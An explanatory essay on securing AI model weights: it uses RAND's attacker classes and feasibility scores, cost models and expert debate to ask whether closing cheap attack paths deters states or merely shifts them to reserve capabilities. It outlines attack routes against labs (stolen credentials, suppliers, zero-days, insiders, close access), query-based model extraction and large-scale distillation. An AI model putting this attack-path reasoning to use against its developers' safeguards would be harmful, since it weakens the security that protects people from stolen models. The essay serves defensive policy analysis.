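# Whether hardening cheap attack paths protects AI labs or only forces states to reveal reserves

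## What AI labs protect, from whom, and why the value of basic hardening is disputed

AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, spend part of their security budget on preventing others from copying their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Hardening means closing a route to the weights, or making an attack by that route more expensive or less likely to succeed. Basic hardening consists of routine work such as strengthening login checks, updating software promptly and scrutinizing suppliers more closely. Specialists mostly agree on what it takes to keep out amateurs and opportunists. They disagree about what the same measures achieve against a government that badly wants the weights, because it may have more expensive ways in that it has not needed so far.

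### Why the weights are worth stealing

During training, a computer works through a very large body of data and adjusts the model's weights, which are numbers, until the model performs well. A leading model's weights fill terabytes of storage. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training and of the data and research behind it. The thief still needs computing power to run the model, which by the paper's estimate cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

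A thief can therefore use stolen weights at once. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with stolen training methods, which help only a thief who has the computers, data and engineers to apply them. A method can improve many generations of models, though, while a weight file is one model and presumably loses value as better ones appear. Someone can also pass on a method in a short conversation, whereas weights are terabytes of data that have to travel over a network or on a physical device, where the lab has some chance of noticing or blocking them.

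A thief who has the weights is also free of the lab's rules. Many safeguards are in the weights or close to them, and according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a thief could remove these safeguards and redistribute an unrestricted version of the model. This is much easier than training a model. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, notes that customising a model with openly released weights typically takes far less knowledge, money and computing power than building one.

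A lab can cancel a stolen password or cut off a customer who misuses its online service, but it cannot disable a copy of its model weights on someone else's machine. The lab still has the original, so it may not notice anything missing, and the new holder can make more copies. Nevo and colleagues count at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly; the press reports they cite concern a Meta model and a Mistral model. Those were leaks; no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

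### The ways in

An attack path is a complete route from outside an organisation to what the attacker wants. An attacker with stolen credentials logs in as an employee, using a password or access key that the employee gave away or left exposed. Known flaws are software mistakes that the maker has heard about, and usually fixed, but that remain open on the lab's machines. An attacker who goes through a supplier tampers with software or equipment the lab uses, or breaks into a firm that holds the lab's information. A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to the maker, so no patch exists when an attacker uses it. Insiders misuse legitimate access, whether for money, under threat, or because a government placed them in the job. Close-access operations need people or equipment physically near the target, for instance to enter a data centre or pick up the signals that hardware gives off.

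Nevo and colleagues divide the field more finely, into 38 "attack vectors" in nine categories. A vector is a single technique, and a real operation usually chains several into one path. They listed a vector only if there was evidence of its successful use in the real world, if most of the experts who commented called it new but likely, or if several experts testified to uses that never became public.

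### RAND's classes of attack and levels of protection

The terms for classifying attackers come from Nevo and colleagues (2024), published by RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. There are five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, each defined by the people, time and money behind an operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What the operation starts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
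| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has far fewer resources but real access |
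| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, including human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

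The rows are classes of operation, so one government can appear in several. RAND estimates that the most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 operations. The class a lab faces therefore depends on how highly a government prioritizes its weights, as well as on that government's capabilities. Each class also includes the abilities of all the classes below it, so a state with zero-days can still send a phishing email.

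Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the five classes. A system at SL3, for example, can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates and insiders. The assurance is weaker at the higher levels, and RAND defines SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the strongest states. Basic hardening corresponds roughly to SL1 and SL2, which consist of standard good practice applied everywhere. SL3 adds an insider-threat programme and cuts the number of people who can reach the weights. SL4 moves critical protections into hardware and physically limits how fast data can leave. SL5 keeps the weights on a completely isolated network except when the model is serving users. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable.

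Later work, including the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), has adopted the scale. Labs themselves tend to commit only to lower levels. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage in which Anthropic committed to resisting state programmes only where these use broad, untargeted techniques.

### How feasible each vector is, and who judged it

Nevo and colleagues score each pairing of attack vector and attacker class from 1 to 5, according to the chance that a single operation succeeds. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 per cent, each further point raises the range by 20 percentage points, and 5 means more than 80 per cent. A selection of the scores follows.

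| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Known flaws with a patch available | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Services and equipment from suppliers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| A ready supply of zero-days | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Bribing or recruiting an insider | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
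| Placing a candidate in a job | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Side channels, such as stray signals from hardware | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

An OC5 operation scores 5 on 20 of the 38 vectors, an OC4 operation on nine, and an OC3 operation on two. Some vectors count as state-only because the three lower classes score 1 and OC4 or OC5 scores higher. The report lists eight of these in one chapter and "about a dozen" in its summary, but its scores yield nine.

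All of this rests on expert judgement. The team interviewed 32 people, including 14 who worked at leading AI companies and six government security specialists. The experts proposed scores, reacted to provisional results and debated them in workshops, though most commented on only a minority of the vectors. The published figures are rough centres of opinion rather than calculated averages. The team overruled experts when the record of actual attacks contradicted them, for instance when someone called an attack infeasible for a class of attacker that had already carried it out.

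Unless a vector is about beating a particular defence, the experts assumed that the target was an average technology company with only the protection available to everyone, equivalent to SL1. So the 20 high scores for OC5 describe the methods open to a top-priority state operation before a lab hardens. They give little indication of each vector's odds of success afterwards, which is what is disputed. Success also means only that the attack directly helps toward stealing the weights, so a 5 for recruiting an insider is far from an 80 per cent chance of stealing them.

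The experts also had to combine three judgments into one number: whether the weakness exists, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk of doing so if the theft required it. A middling score for a state may therefore mean that the state lacks the ability, or that it has the ability but would hesitate to use it. The scores cannot distinguish these cases, and the difference matters to an argument about capabilities that states hold back.

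The experts also agreed much less about OC4 and OC5, the categories that matter most to this dispute, than about OC1 to OC3. They differed especially over side channels and ready supplies of zero-days. Many of the national security specialists said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. If they are right, counting only public cases would make such attacks look rarer and harder than they are.

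### Two views of the same measures

One view holds that hardening helps mainly by closing cheap attack paths, meaning those that require little money or time from a given attacker and involve little risk of exposure or loss of future use. Most attackers have no other way in, so they fail. The few who do must spend more money and time to get the same weights, with a greater risk of discovery. Some of the experts RAND consulted went further and thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every class of attacker, including OC5.

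The other view is that closing cheap paths gains a lab little against the attacker it fears most, a state with capabilities in reserve. A reserve is a working capability that a state holds back because a cheaper path suffices or because use could expose it. Closing the cheap path gives the state a reason to use its reserve, so it escalates to a costlier path against the same target, such as a zero-day, a recruited employee or close access. RAND heard an extreme form of this view from experts who claimed that no system could ever present a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation.

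### The question in exact form

The central empirical question in the dispute is how much closing a cheap attack path lowers the chance that a given attacker obtains the weights.

"Given" matters because the answer may be large for a criminal group and close to zero for an intelligence service, and a single figure for a lab's security would hide this difference. The chance must also cover a stated period, such as a year, because repeated attempts make a success more likely. Five independent attempts with a 20 per cent chance each give roughly a two-in-three chance that at least one succeeds.

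Let *p* be the chance that the attacker obtains the weights within the year while the cheap path stands open. Once the lab has closed it, let *q* be the chance that the attacker carries on by other means, and *s* the chance that an attacker who carries on succeeds within the year. The gain from hardening is then

gain = *p* − (*q* × *s*).

Closing a cheap path can reduce one attacker's chance of success far more than another's, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a criminal group has a 50 per cent chance through the cheap path. After the path is closed, the group carries on one time in five and then succeeds one time in ten, so its chance drops to 2 per cent. A state that starts at 90 per cent, carries on 95 per cent of the time and then succeeds 90 per cent of the time drops only to about 86 per cent, for the same spending by the lab. Sceptics of hardening hold that a determined state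 resembles this second case, with *q* and *s* both close to 1. Anyone who disagrees has to explain why at least one of the two should be well below that.

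## What makes an attack path cheap and a capability a reserve

After a lab closes the easiest attack path, whether an attacker continues depends on the cost of the next one, including costs other than money. If the attacker continues, its success depends largely on the capabilities it already has, rather than those it could develop.

### Four kinds of cost

Using an attack path takes money and time, and the attacker risks exposure and the loss of a capability it could have used again.

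Money is the easiest of an attack's requirements to measure, though it can be the smallest. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give full remote control of a computer, but somebody still has to get the cable into the building. Also, only the money the attacker has yet to spend matters. Security teams often estimate what an attack would cost from scratch, for instance $500,000 to buy or develop a way of running code through the Chrome browser. RAND warns that this overstates the cost to a state, which has often paid for the capability already and can use it many times.

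Criminals usually have to earn the full price back. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) puts this as a formula, in which an exploit is working attack code that takes advantage of a flaw:

value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit.

The cost of an exploit falls much more slowly than the number of potential victims. An exploit for an application with 10,000 users is cheaper than one for an application with 10 million, but far less than a thousand times cheaper. Criminals therefore tend to spread the cost over many victims, unless they have a particularly profitable target. A lab's weights are a single target, so a criminal who needs a custom-made exploit has to recover its whole cost from one theft.

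Time covers the months an operation takes and the staff it ties up. Weights lose value as better models appear, so those stolen by a slow path may be worth little by the time the attacker gets them. Paths that need people on site can be very slow. According to a press report that RAND cites, the Stuxnet operation against Iran's nuclear plant at Natanz involved several front companies to get one mechanic inside, and attacks on five suppliers beforehand.

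Exposure means that someone finds out who was behind the operation, which can lead to arrests, sanctions or retaliation. That risk can deter a state from using an easy path. RAND judges that a state would not find it too difficult to seize a data centre with soldiers, but expects the seizure to provoke significant retaliation. Recruiting an employee carries less of this risk than people assume, because the recruiter can lie about who they work for, so an employee who reports the approach may be unable to name the government behind it.

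An attacker loses a capability when defenders learn enough to stop it working, for example when a software maker patches the flaw or the police arrest the agent. Loss and exposure often come together, but either can happen alone. A software maker can fix a zero-day without learning who used it, and a government that others publicly blame for phishing can send more phishing emails the next day. The risk of loss may be small for any one use. RAND expects that a state that had found a way to undermine widely used encryption would ration its use, because each use adds to the chance of detection. It still thinks the state could easily use the method 10,000 times a year.

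*Modelling the costs and benefits of Honeynets*, a paper on networks of decoy computers, assumes that most attacks cost about the same and that attackers pick the one they expect to work rather than the cheapest one. That may be reasonable for someone probing a server, but hardly for a choice between a stolen password and a physical break-in. The paper also considers that an attacker might plausibly begin with the cheapest method and escalate, or begin with the best tools to avoid detection. Both orders fit a theory based on cost if, as the paper suggests, the risk of detection counts as a cost.

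### What counts as a reserve

A capability that a state holds back counts as a reserve only if it works against the lab in question. For example, a zero-day in a phone is not a reserve against a lab if phones can't reach its sensitive systems.

A capability counts as a reserve only once a state has built it. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) describes how attempts to build one can fail. A team may search for months without finding a suitable flaw, find one that does not give enough control, or build an exploit that the target's protections defeat. A state that starts building only after the lab has closed the cheap path therefore faces a delay and a real chance of ending up with nothing. The claim that hardening only forces states to reveal reserves is thus much stronger for states with finished capabilities than for states that have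 only large budgets.

A capability that a state is already using against the lab is not a reserve either, even if nobody has detected it. The CIA and German intelligence, for example, secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and used it for decades to read classified messages from dozens of countries. If a state already has this kind of access to a lab, closing another path does not provoke or prevent the theft.

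Once defenders know about a capability and can stop it, it works only against organisations that have not acted. This usually happens to a zero-day after the patch comes out, and basic hardening in the form of prompt updates then protects a lab. The owner of a capability may not know how secret it still is. RAND describes a flaw known to the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, that a Chinese group had acquired and was using at least four years before its public discovery.

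Some capabilities fall between these categories. An agent who already works at the lab but has not received instructions is a reserve. A trained agent who has not yet applied for a job is closer to an unbuilt capability, but is perhaps only a few months from becoming a reserve. Technology companies select people by similar criteria, and a state can train candidates before it chooses a target. Chinese law requires people who find software flaws to tell the government before they tell the product's maker, and RAND infers that the government sees most flaws reported from China before a patch exists. The state gives up little by using these flaws, because many will soon be worthless anyway.

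Even decades later, outsiders may be unable to tell whether a capability was held in reserve or secretly used. By 1974, IBM had discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of breaking ciphers, and the NSA already knew of it. Academics published it only in the late 1980s. In the meantime, the NSA used its knowledge to strengthen an American encryption standard. RAND's account does not establish whether the agency also used the method against other countries' ciphers.

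### One path, several prices

Recruiting an insider may be easy for a state and hard for a criminal. A government can imprison people and reach an employee's relatives if they live on its territory. RAND cites accusations that Russia forced Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening to kill their families. Criminals can make threats too, but they have no prisons or courts and run a greater risk of arrest if the employee goes to the police. The state has this advantage only over some employees, and if it has no hold over anyone with access to the weights, it has to rely on money or persuasion.

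How easily an attacker can use an insider also depends on what the insider has to take. RAND's experts gave bribery the lowest possible score as a way for the two weakest classes of attacker to steal weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked specialists about the theft of training methods, which a person can give away in conversation. Those specialists rated human-intelligence threats as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker.

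"The supplier path" covers many paths with very different costs. A supplier's weak account may be cheap for any attacker to exploit. Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, benefited from a breach of the login provider Okta that began at one of Okta's contractors. The breach gave the group access to 366 companies, by RAND's count. A group based in China used a subcontractor's stolen credential to break into the US government's personnel office and reach tens of millions of security-clearance records. Other supplier paths, such as the purchase of Crypto AG, are realistic only for states.

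A zero-day can be cheaper than social engineering for an intelligence service with a large stock, although zero-days are usually considered expensive and RAND calls social engineering (deceiving employees) relatively cheap and low in risk. RAND contrasts an attacker who has two zero-days with one who has 50. If using a zero-day exposes it, the first attacker loses half its stock and the second loses a fiftieth. If the lab has also introduced login keys that resist ordinary phishing, social engineering may now require an officer to spend a year winning an employee's trust, and a service with 50 zero-days and a deadline could well find it cheaper to use one of them.

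In RAND's feasibility scores, the order of attack paths depends on the attacker. Direct physical access scores higher than a ready supply of zero-days for a crime syndicate (OC3), but lower for a standard operation by a capable state (OC4). RAND's scale ranks attackers, but no similar ranking of paths holds for all of them. A lab that closes the cheapest path for one attacker may therefore leave cheaper paths open to another.

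### An invented example with three attackers and five paths

Closing a path affects attackers very differently, even if they all face the same prices. In this invented example, all amounts are in millions of dollars. The weights are worth 2 to a criminal, 15 to a contractor that steals for paying clients, and 1,000 to a state. Each attacker multiplies a path's chance of success by the value of the weights, subtracts the cost, and takes the path with the highest result. If no result is positive, the attacker stops. The last three columns give the results.

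| Path | Cost | Chance of success | Criminal | Contractor | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 7.4 | 499.9 |
| Supplier | 1 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 5 | 399 |
| Held zero-day | 8 | 0.5 | −7 | −0.5 | 492 |
| Insider | 10 | 0.4 | −9.2 | −4 | 390 |
| Close access | 20 | 0.5 | −19 | −12.5 | 480 |

With every path open, all three attackers use stolen credentials. When the lab closes that path, the criminal has no profitable path left and stops. The contractor moves to the supplier, and its chance of success drops from 50 to 40 per cent. The state moves to the zero-day, pays 8 instead of 0.1, and succeeds as often as before. If the lab closes the supplier path as well, the contractor also stops, but the state is unaffected. Together, the two measures reduce the chance of success by 50 percentage points for both the criminal and the contractor, and by zero for the state.

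The state chooses the zero-day over the supplier, although the zero-day costs 7 million more. It values the weights at a billion, so an extra tenth of a chance of getting them is worth 100 million, and differences of a few million in cost hardly affect its choice. A path is worth taking if the attacker values the weights at more than the path's cost divided by its chance of success. In millions, that threshold is 0.2 for stolen credentials, 2.5 for the supplier, 16 for the zero-day, 25 for the insider and 40 for close access. Any attacker who values the weights at more than 40 million will therefore carry on until every path is closed. The contractor's decision is much more sensitive to small changes in value. It stops because it values the weights at 15 million, but at 17 million it would have bought or built the zero-day.

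The assumption that each attacker makes only one attempt matters a lot. If the state can make independent attempts on all five paths in turn, at least one succeeds 95.5 per cent of the time. Closing the credentials path lowers this to 91 per cent, and closing the supplier path lowers it to 85 per cent. So the gain against the state is small but no longer zero. A state that can try again would also use the supplier before the zero-day, because a failed supplier attack costs only 1 million. If a failed attempt would alert the lab, the state would have reason to use the zero-day first.

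The example also leaves out detection. A lab that notices an intruder halfway may be able to stop the theft, so the chances of success should depend on how well the lab monitors its systems, perhaps more so for longer paths. A measure that works however the attacker got in, such as a limit on how much data can leave, would lower all five chances and so affect the state too.

The table also leaves out reuse. The cost of 8 for the zero-day is too high if the state can use it again elsewhere, and possibly too low if discovery at the lab would end other operations that depend on the same zero-day. Giving every attacker the same costs is unrealistic for the reasons given above, and most criminals hold no zero-day at all. A real lab has no such table and has to guess the costs, chances and values, mostly from attacks that other people have detected.

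### Why incident records show the cheapest path

If an investigator recorded every theft in the example while all the paths were open, every entry would list stolen credentials as the path used. The criminal's entries would look the same as the state's, even though the criminal has no other profitable path and the state has four.

Records of real attacks have the same limitation. *Software Updates Strategies* (2022) covers 350 campaigns between 2008 and 2020 by 86 "advanced persistent threats", the industry's term for skilled groups that pursue a target over a long period, many of them for states. More than half of the campaigns exploited no software flaw and relied heavily on targeted phishing, according to *Are Software Updates Useless Against Advanced Persistent Threats?* (2023), which discusses the same cases. When groups did exploit a flaw, a patch was often already available.

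Pesoli and colleagues collect broader figures from 2025 reports, which also show a mixture of methods. The telecommunications company Verizon attributes 22 per cent of breaches to abused credentials, 20 per cent to exploited flaws and 16 per cent to phishing. The security firm Mandiant lists exploited flaws as the most common way in, at 33 per cent of the cases where it could identify one. The two firms see different victims, and neither firm's figure for exploited flaws separates new flaws from old ones.

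Skilled groups that rely on phishing may still have better tools. Pesoli and colleagues argue that attackers look for the cheapest reliable path to their goal, so they have no reason to use a zero-day while phishing works. The records also miss some of the zero-days that attackers do use, because victims often do not report to the firms that compile the data, and software makers may patch a flaw without fully explaining it in public. The security researcher Richard Clayton, quoted in *Are Software Updates Useless Against Advanced Persistent Threats?*, similarly said that researchers may be counting the dim attackers who got caught while the smart ones got through.

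This reasoning does not show that large reserves exist. A state with 50 unused zero-days and a state with none would leave much the same record of incidents as long as phishing worked for both. Evidence about reserves has to come from elsewhere, such as leaks of an intelligence agency's own files. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that leaked CIA documents described zero-days for phones, personal computers, routers and web browsers. Such an inventory is better evidence of capability than any count of incidents, but it does not show which items the agency was holding back and which it was already using.

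### Waiting for attackers to reveal the order

If incidents reveal which path is cheapest, a defender might save money by waiting for them before buying defences. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) models this idea with a defender who protects one asset against 25 possible threats and can buy a defence against each. The defender knows the price of every defence but has only an estimate of what each attack costs the attacker. The attacker knows the true costs and, in each round, uses the cheapest threat still open if it is profitable. The defender can then buy more defences.

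Böhme and Moore compare this defender with one who must buy all defences at the start. Their results depend on how far the true attack costs may differ from the estimates:

| | No uncertainty | Level 1 | Level 4 | Level 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defences bought, one chance to invest | 11 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Rounds with an attack | 0% | 2.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Defences bought at the start, later purchases allowed | 11 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
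| Rounds with an attack | 0% | 6.1% | 15.7% | 32.7% |

A defender who knows the true order of attack paths by cost closes the 11 cheapest, and the attacker gives up. Under moderate uncertainty, a defender with only one chance to invest buys an extra defence. A defender who can buy more later starts with nine and accepts more attacks, but earns a return of 52.8 per cent on security spending instead of 31.2 per cent, because it spends less on paths that nobody would have used. When uncertainty is high, the defender with one chance buys nothing, because any selection of defences is likely to miss the path the attacker would use. A lab that sees no hope of guessing a state's reserves could decide to buy nothing for the same reason.

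Böhme and Moore illustrate the model with British bank cards. When the banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell as expected, but the banks had not foreseen how quickly criminals would move to foreign cash machines and to purchases made without the card present. The banks then began issuing card readers for online payments. They could learn this way because each fraud cost them only a small part of their assets.

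The model's figures depend on a similar assumption. The asset is worth $1 million and each attack costs the defender $25,000, or 2.5 per cent of that. At the first level of uncertainty, the defender who waits is attacked in an additional 3.7 per cent of rounds, which costs about $925 a round on average. If each attack destroyed the asset's whole value, the same difference would cost about $37,000 a round, and nothing would be left to defend after the first attack. The theft of a dangerous model's weights is much closer to this second case, because the lab cannot recall the copy.

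Waiting also works only if the defender notices the attack. A bank notices when money is missing, but a lab may never learn of a theft. Even when the lab notices, it learns about the path the attacker found cheapest, so it would learn about a state's reserves last.

Waiting is more defensible when the loss falls short of a complete theft. Failed attempts and attacks on other companies reveal cheap paths while the lab keeps its weights. Losing one model may also be acceptable if it is weak and soon out of date, since the lab can protect the next one better. But if a model would be dangerous in the wrong hands, the lab needs to learn how the paths rank by cost before anyone uses them. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the iterated weakest link model by adding early investment in software security, which reduces the defender's uncertainty and raises the attacker's costs. A lab can do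 something similar by paying testers to attack it, but they will find only paths within their own means, which may not include the ones a state holds in reserve.

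## The argument that a determined state will escalate, premise by premise

Written out in full, the case against relying on basic hardening has four premises:

1. Some state values the weights at more than the money, time and exposure that an open path would cost it.
2. This state already holds a path that works against a hardened lab.
3. Using up that path costs the state less than the weights are worth.
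4. The path succeeds about as often as the cheap one did.

If all four premises are true, closing the cheap paths barely lowers this state's chance of getting the weights. A "hardened" lab here is one that has closed its cheap paths and done little else. Premises 2 and 4 are harder to defend for a lab with much stronger protection, and sceptics do not always say which kind of lab they mean.

### Why the conclusion needs every premise

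The gain from hardening is *p* − (*q* × *s*). Premises 1 and 3 are reasons to expect a high *q*, the chance that the state carries on after hardening, because it does so only if the weights justify a harder attack. Premises 2 and 4 are reasons to expect a high *s*, the chance that it then succeeds. The invented figures below set *p*, the chance of success through the cheap path, at 90 per cent.

| After hardening | *q* | *s* | Chance of theft | Gain in percentage points |
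|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four premises hold | 95% | 90% | 85.5% | 4.5 |
| Premise 1 fails: the weights are not worth the effort | 20% | 90% | 18% | 72 |
| Premise 2 fails: the state has to build a path first | 95% | 20% | 19% | 71 |
| Premise 3 fails: the state saves its path for another target | 30% | 90% | 27% | 63 |
| Premise 4 fails: the path works much less often | 95% | 30% | 28.5% | 61.5 |

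Mild doubts about several premises also add up. If the state carries on 80 per cent of the time and then succeeds 70 per cent of the time, its chance of theft is 56 per cent. That is 34 points lower than without hardening, although no premise has clearly failed.

The costs in premises 1 and 3 should be added together. Suppose the weights are worth $100 million to a state, the operation costs $60 million, and the zero-day it would use up is worth $70 million against other targets. Either cost alone is less than the weights are worth, but together they come to $130 million, so the state should not try to steal the weights.

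Warnings about state attackers often list only the attackers' capabilities. Such a list can establish that a state is able to escalate, which is roughly premise 2. The state may still decide that the weights are not worth an attack, or save its attack path for something more important, and if it does attack, it may fail.

A state that is already inside the lab, undetected, doesn't need to escalate. Evidence of such an intruder is a good reason to be pessimistic about the lab's security, but it doesn't support the argument that a determined state will escalate.

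### Who holds which part

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage half-jokingly uses "security doomer" to mean someone who believes that nobody can protect AI systems from theft by sophisticated states, or at least that protecting them would slow research too much to be worth the effort. The first belief amounts to premises 2 and 4, without any claim about whether a state would bother. The second is a judgement about priorities, which someone could hold even if they think strong protection works.

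Brundage, an AI policy researcher, is not a doomer, but he comes close to the doomers' conclusion about labs that rely on their own efforts. He accepts that an attacker has many possible ways in and needs to succeed only once. Labs' rivals are at most a few months behind, so labs add security gradually, and only as far as they think competition allows. He expects this to be too little to stop sophisticated states from stealing the very powerful systems he thinks are coming soon.

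Some participants in online discussions of AI safety are even more pessimistic. In one exchange, the proposed target was for a top-priority Chinese operation to fail 80 to 90 per cent of the time over two years. A sceptic with experience of formal security work replied that nobody could reasonably expect to protect a file in use for that long, and that labs would never accept the isolation and supplier controls needed to try. If the sceptic is right about the strongest measures, premise 2 certainly holds for basic ones, but premise 4 does not follow. The target allows at most a 20 per cent chance of theft over two years, or about 11 per cent a year. A lab with a 29 per cent annual chance of theft would miss the target badly but would still be far safer than one with a 90 per cent annual chance.

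*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), from the firm Gladstone AI, makes the most alarming factual claims. It draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists and concludes that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris about two flaws at the company. One gave access to the weights of its most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee take weights off the servers undetected. He said that security teams and managers knew about both and left them open for months.

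These are cheap attack paths, so if the researcher's account is accurate, an attacker might not have needed a reserve. The account doesn't show what a state would have done if OpenAI had fixed both flaws promptly. Harris and Harris do not regard hardening as futile. They want the NSA to work directly with all the leading labs, and they want new data centres designed with security from the start. But they believe the improvements labs had made by 2025 were too small to keep the labs ahead of Chinese operations, which is a version of premises 2 and 4 limited to labs at that time.

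In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025) calls asking companies to defend themselves against a determined state "a recipe for failure". He wants government-audited data centres and vetted staff for the most dangerous models, so he too expects sufficiently strong protection to help. Much of his evidence about the labs comes from Harris and Harris, so the two texts should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

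AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, a commentary on what a government-run "Manhattan Project" for AI would need, makes the strongest version of premise 1. It argues that if such a project succeeded, rivals would feel justified in nearly any effort to infiltrate and plunder it. This claim concerns rivals' motives for attacking a project that does not exist.

Other strategists focus on sabotage. They argue that a state that fears a rival's AI project may threaten to disrupt it, and that if states all make such threats, this could deter everyone from racing for dominance. Brundage mentions something like this as the best outcome a pessimist might hope for. A state that can't steal weights could still carry out such a threat, because a saboteur has to get in but doesn't have to get terabytes of data out.

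### Brundage's reply to the doomers

Brundage would concentrate on protecting the weights instead of trying to protect everything, because he thinks keeping most training methods secret would cost too much. Hardly anyone needs direct access to the weight file to use the model, not even most of the lab's own researchers. The lab can therefore restrict what travels through the data centre's cables and require several people to approve any transfer of weights. He admits this is difficult but has yet to see an argument that it is impossible.

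He aims to make stealing the weights much more expensive than recreating them. A lab that achieved this would undermine premise 1 for any state able to train a comparable model. It would do less to discourage a state that lacks the chips or engineers, or that cannot wait for its own model.

Brundage supports his optimism with two precedents. Nobody has stolen a nuclear weapon and used it on San Francisco or New York, although plenty of people would like to and the weapons have to stay ready for use. Companies also routinely protect the private keys that secure internet connections, even though billions of people rely on them every day.

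The first precedent is weak because a warhead is a physical object, and its owner notices when it is gone. The second is closer, since a thief can copy a key like any other file. But Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of weight security, sees an important difference between keys and models. He told AI Frontiers that decades of trial and error have shown that a system can use a key 100 million times without revealing it. There is no comparable assurance for an AI model connected to the internet, and researchers have already extracted parts of an OpenAI model by sending it queries. Brundage knows of such attacks and considers them a solvable technical problem. He may be right, but the solution would have to withstand years of attack before anyone could trust it as they trust cryptography.

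Even if Brundage is right, sceptics can still maintain that basic hardening, such as using better passwords and installing updates promptly, does little against a determined state. Filtered cables and transfers that need several signatures go well beyond those basics, so sceptics could accept that they might work without giving up this narrower point.

### What a theft adds when substitutes exist

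A state gains from a theft only what it could not get more cheaply in another way. For premise 1, the relevant value is therefore

worth of the theft = value of having the weights − value of the best substitute.

In the earlier five-path example, the state valued the weights at $1,000 million and would pursue every path as long as the weights were worth more than $40 million to it. A substitute that delivers 90 per cent of the value leaves the theft worth $100 million, and the state behaves as before. At 97 per cent the theft is worth $30 million, so close access no longer pays, but a zero-day or an insider still does. At 99 per cent it is worth $10 million, and the state gives up once the lab has closed the credentials and supplier paths. If these invented values are at all realistic, a substitute has to be nearly perfect to change the decision of a state that starts out very determined.

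One substitute is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. The new model learns to imitate the original's behaviour using its own weights, so whoever trains it doesn't need the original's weights. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cyber-defence agency CISA said that China-based companies were distilling leading American models, as Townsend reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026).

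Anthropic had made a more specific accusation in February. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of distilling Claude*, the company said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had created more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and generated over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That is roughly 670 exchanges per account, which an ordinary customer could also reach. The figures are an allegation by a competitor of the three firms. If they are about right, the firms obtained something valuable through the service Anthropic sells, and installing updates promptly and strengthening staff logins would not have stopped them.

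The campaign may also be weak evidence that Claude's weights had not been stolen. A firm that had the weights could generate outputs on its own computers and would not need thousands of fake accounts. So the three firms probably did not have the weights, at least for the models they were querying. An intelligence service could still have had them and kept them from the firms, perhaps to hide the theft.

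The closer a distilled copy comes to the original model, the less a rival gains by stealing the weights. Brundage notes that even if DeepSeek's R1 imitated OpenAI's o1, as some people suspected, it still did worse than OpenAI's best models on various tests. He also expects that a rival will sometimes want the original weights, for instance because it needs the underlying model from before the final stages of training.

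Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are another substitute. Moonshot acknowledges that its Kimi K3 trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It claims, however, that K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch, as CBS News reported in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. These are Moonshot's claims about its own model, but a state that can download a near-frontier model for free has less reason to risk an operation against a lab.

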